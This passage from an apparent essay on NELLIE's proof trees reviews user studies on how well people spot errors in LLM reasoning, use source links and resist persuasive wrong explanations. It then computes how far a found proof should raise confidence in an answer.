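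Finding errors is useful only if readers don't also see errors in sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' study can't show much about these false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured them with 50 participants, who judged reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. Some of it contained a planted error. The results included:

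| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Question split into smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Stored template filled in for the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Of the six formats, splitting a question into smaller ones is most like the decompositions in a proof tree. Participants chose it most often as the format that made errors easy to locate, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate. The evidence is thin because each person judged each format once, so 7.7% is probably 2 people out of 26, and 20.8% is probably 5 out of 24. The error-location rates also aren't fully comparable, because Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the split-question and template formats for questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

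These studies suggest that good presentation helps people find faulty steps, but a tree isn't clearly better than a well-organised list. The strongest evidence for a tree is the result on hard word puzzles. A reader's false alarms matter as much as a step checker's, because rejecting sound proofs loses some of the recall that the search achieved.

### Looking up the leaves

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people benefit from being able to check sources. The 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people answering without help had got each question right. Participants were shown an AI system's answer to each question, which was right for four questions and wrong for four. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources,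 both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone raised accuracy by 10 points when the AI was wrong, but adding an explanation removed most of this benefit. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open a link. Even those who opened one were usually wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

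NELLIE's proofs include the text of each supporting fact, so the reader doesn't have to open a source. This should help readers quickly spot loose matches, such as a proof that supports "a saw requires light" with the fact "seeing requires light". But a web page may also contain evidence against the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it conflicted with its sources. A corpus fact is a single sentence chosen because it fits the hypothesis. Looking up "human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem" confirms that the fact is in the corpus, but not that planting trees is harmful.

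NELLIE could also show readers its best proofs of the rival options as opposing evidence. Si and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing readers explanations both for and against a claim. Compared with a single explanation, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. At these rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the system is right less than 60% of the time.

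### False proofs and bare wrong answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong AI answer lowered people's accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. This difference could be chance, and it is smaller than the 11-point gain from explanations when the AI was right. The wrong answer alone had already persuaded 78% of people, so the explanation had little room to do further harm.

The explanation had a larger effect on how people felt about wrong answers. Their average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. A false proof could do similar harm by stopping readers from asking questions they would have asked if they had seen only the answer.

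People were better at rejecting explanations that contradicted themselves. In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 30% with inconsistent explanations and 17% with consistent ones. But the inconsistent explanations covered only three questions, which may have been easier. Si and colleagues found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly overruling ChatGPT's explanation, given in 41% of cases.

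This is a problem for proof trees because a good step checker removes many of these contradictions before anyone sees the proof. The remaining proofs are sounder on average, but the false ones lack the clue that readers have relied on most. A stricter checker could therefore make false proofs rarer but harder for people to recognise.

The objection about reading time has less support in the data. Explanations added only a few seconds per question in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and they took far less time than passages in Si and colleagues' experiment. But these explanations were single paragraphs, and comparing several multi-level trees for one question would take longer. The contractors who judged maths solutions had only 45 seconds for each.

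### How far a proof should raise confidence

Even before someone reads a proof, the fact that the search found one is some evidence that the answer is right. The 2022 version of NELLIE proved about 52% of right answers and, by the earlier estimate, 23% of wrong options. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right. Out of 100 such answers, 26 of the 50 right ones and 11.5 of the 50 wrong ones would get a proof on average. An answer with a proof would therefore be right 26 times out of 37.5, or about 69% of the time.

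In general, finding a proof multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.52 / 0.23, or about 2.3. A failed search multiplies them by 0.48 / 0.77, or about 0.62.

| Confidence before the search | After a proof appears | After no proof appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 17% |
| 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 71% |

The first row applies to someone who has no idea which of four options is right. However convincing a proof looks, that person should still think the option is more likely wrong than right. The last row matches the earlier audit example, which probably understated how often NELLIE finds proofs for a model's plausible mistakes. If it found proofs for 40% of those mistakes instead of 23%, a proof would raise confidence only from 80% to 84%.

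Reading the proof should change this confidence further only if people approve proofs of right answers more often than proofs of wrong ones. Si and colleagues' participants, when shown ChatGPT's explanations, agreed with its verdicts 87% of the time when the verdicts were right and 65% when they were wrong. If readers approved proofs at the same rates, their approval would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.87 / 0.65, or about 1.3. Someone who started at 50% confidence would reach 69% when the proof appeared and 75% after approving it. Rejecting the proof would instead multiply the odds by 0.13 / 0.35, or about 0.37, and lower confidence from 69% to 46%.

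These figures assume that the reader's mistakes are independent of the checker's. The false proofs that pass a checker probably look better than most bad arguments, so a reader's approval may be weaker evidence than the figures imply. On the hard questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an explanation without links agreed with the AI 78% of the time when it was right and 83% when it was wrong. If people judged proofs this poorly, their approval would be no reason to raise the estimate above 69%.
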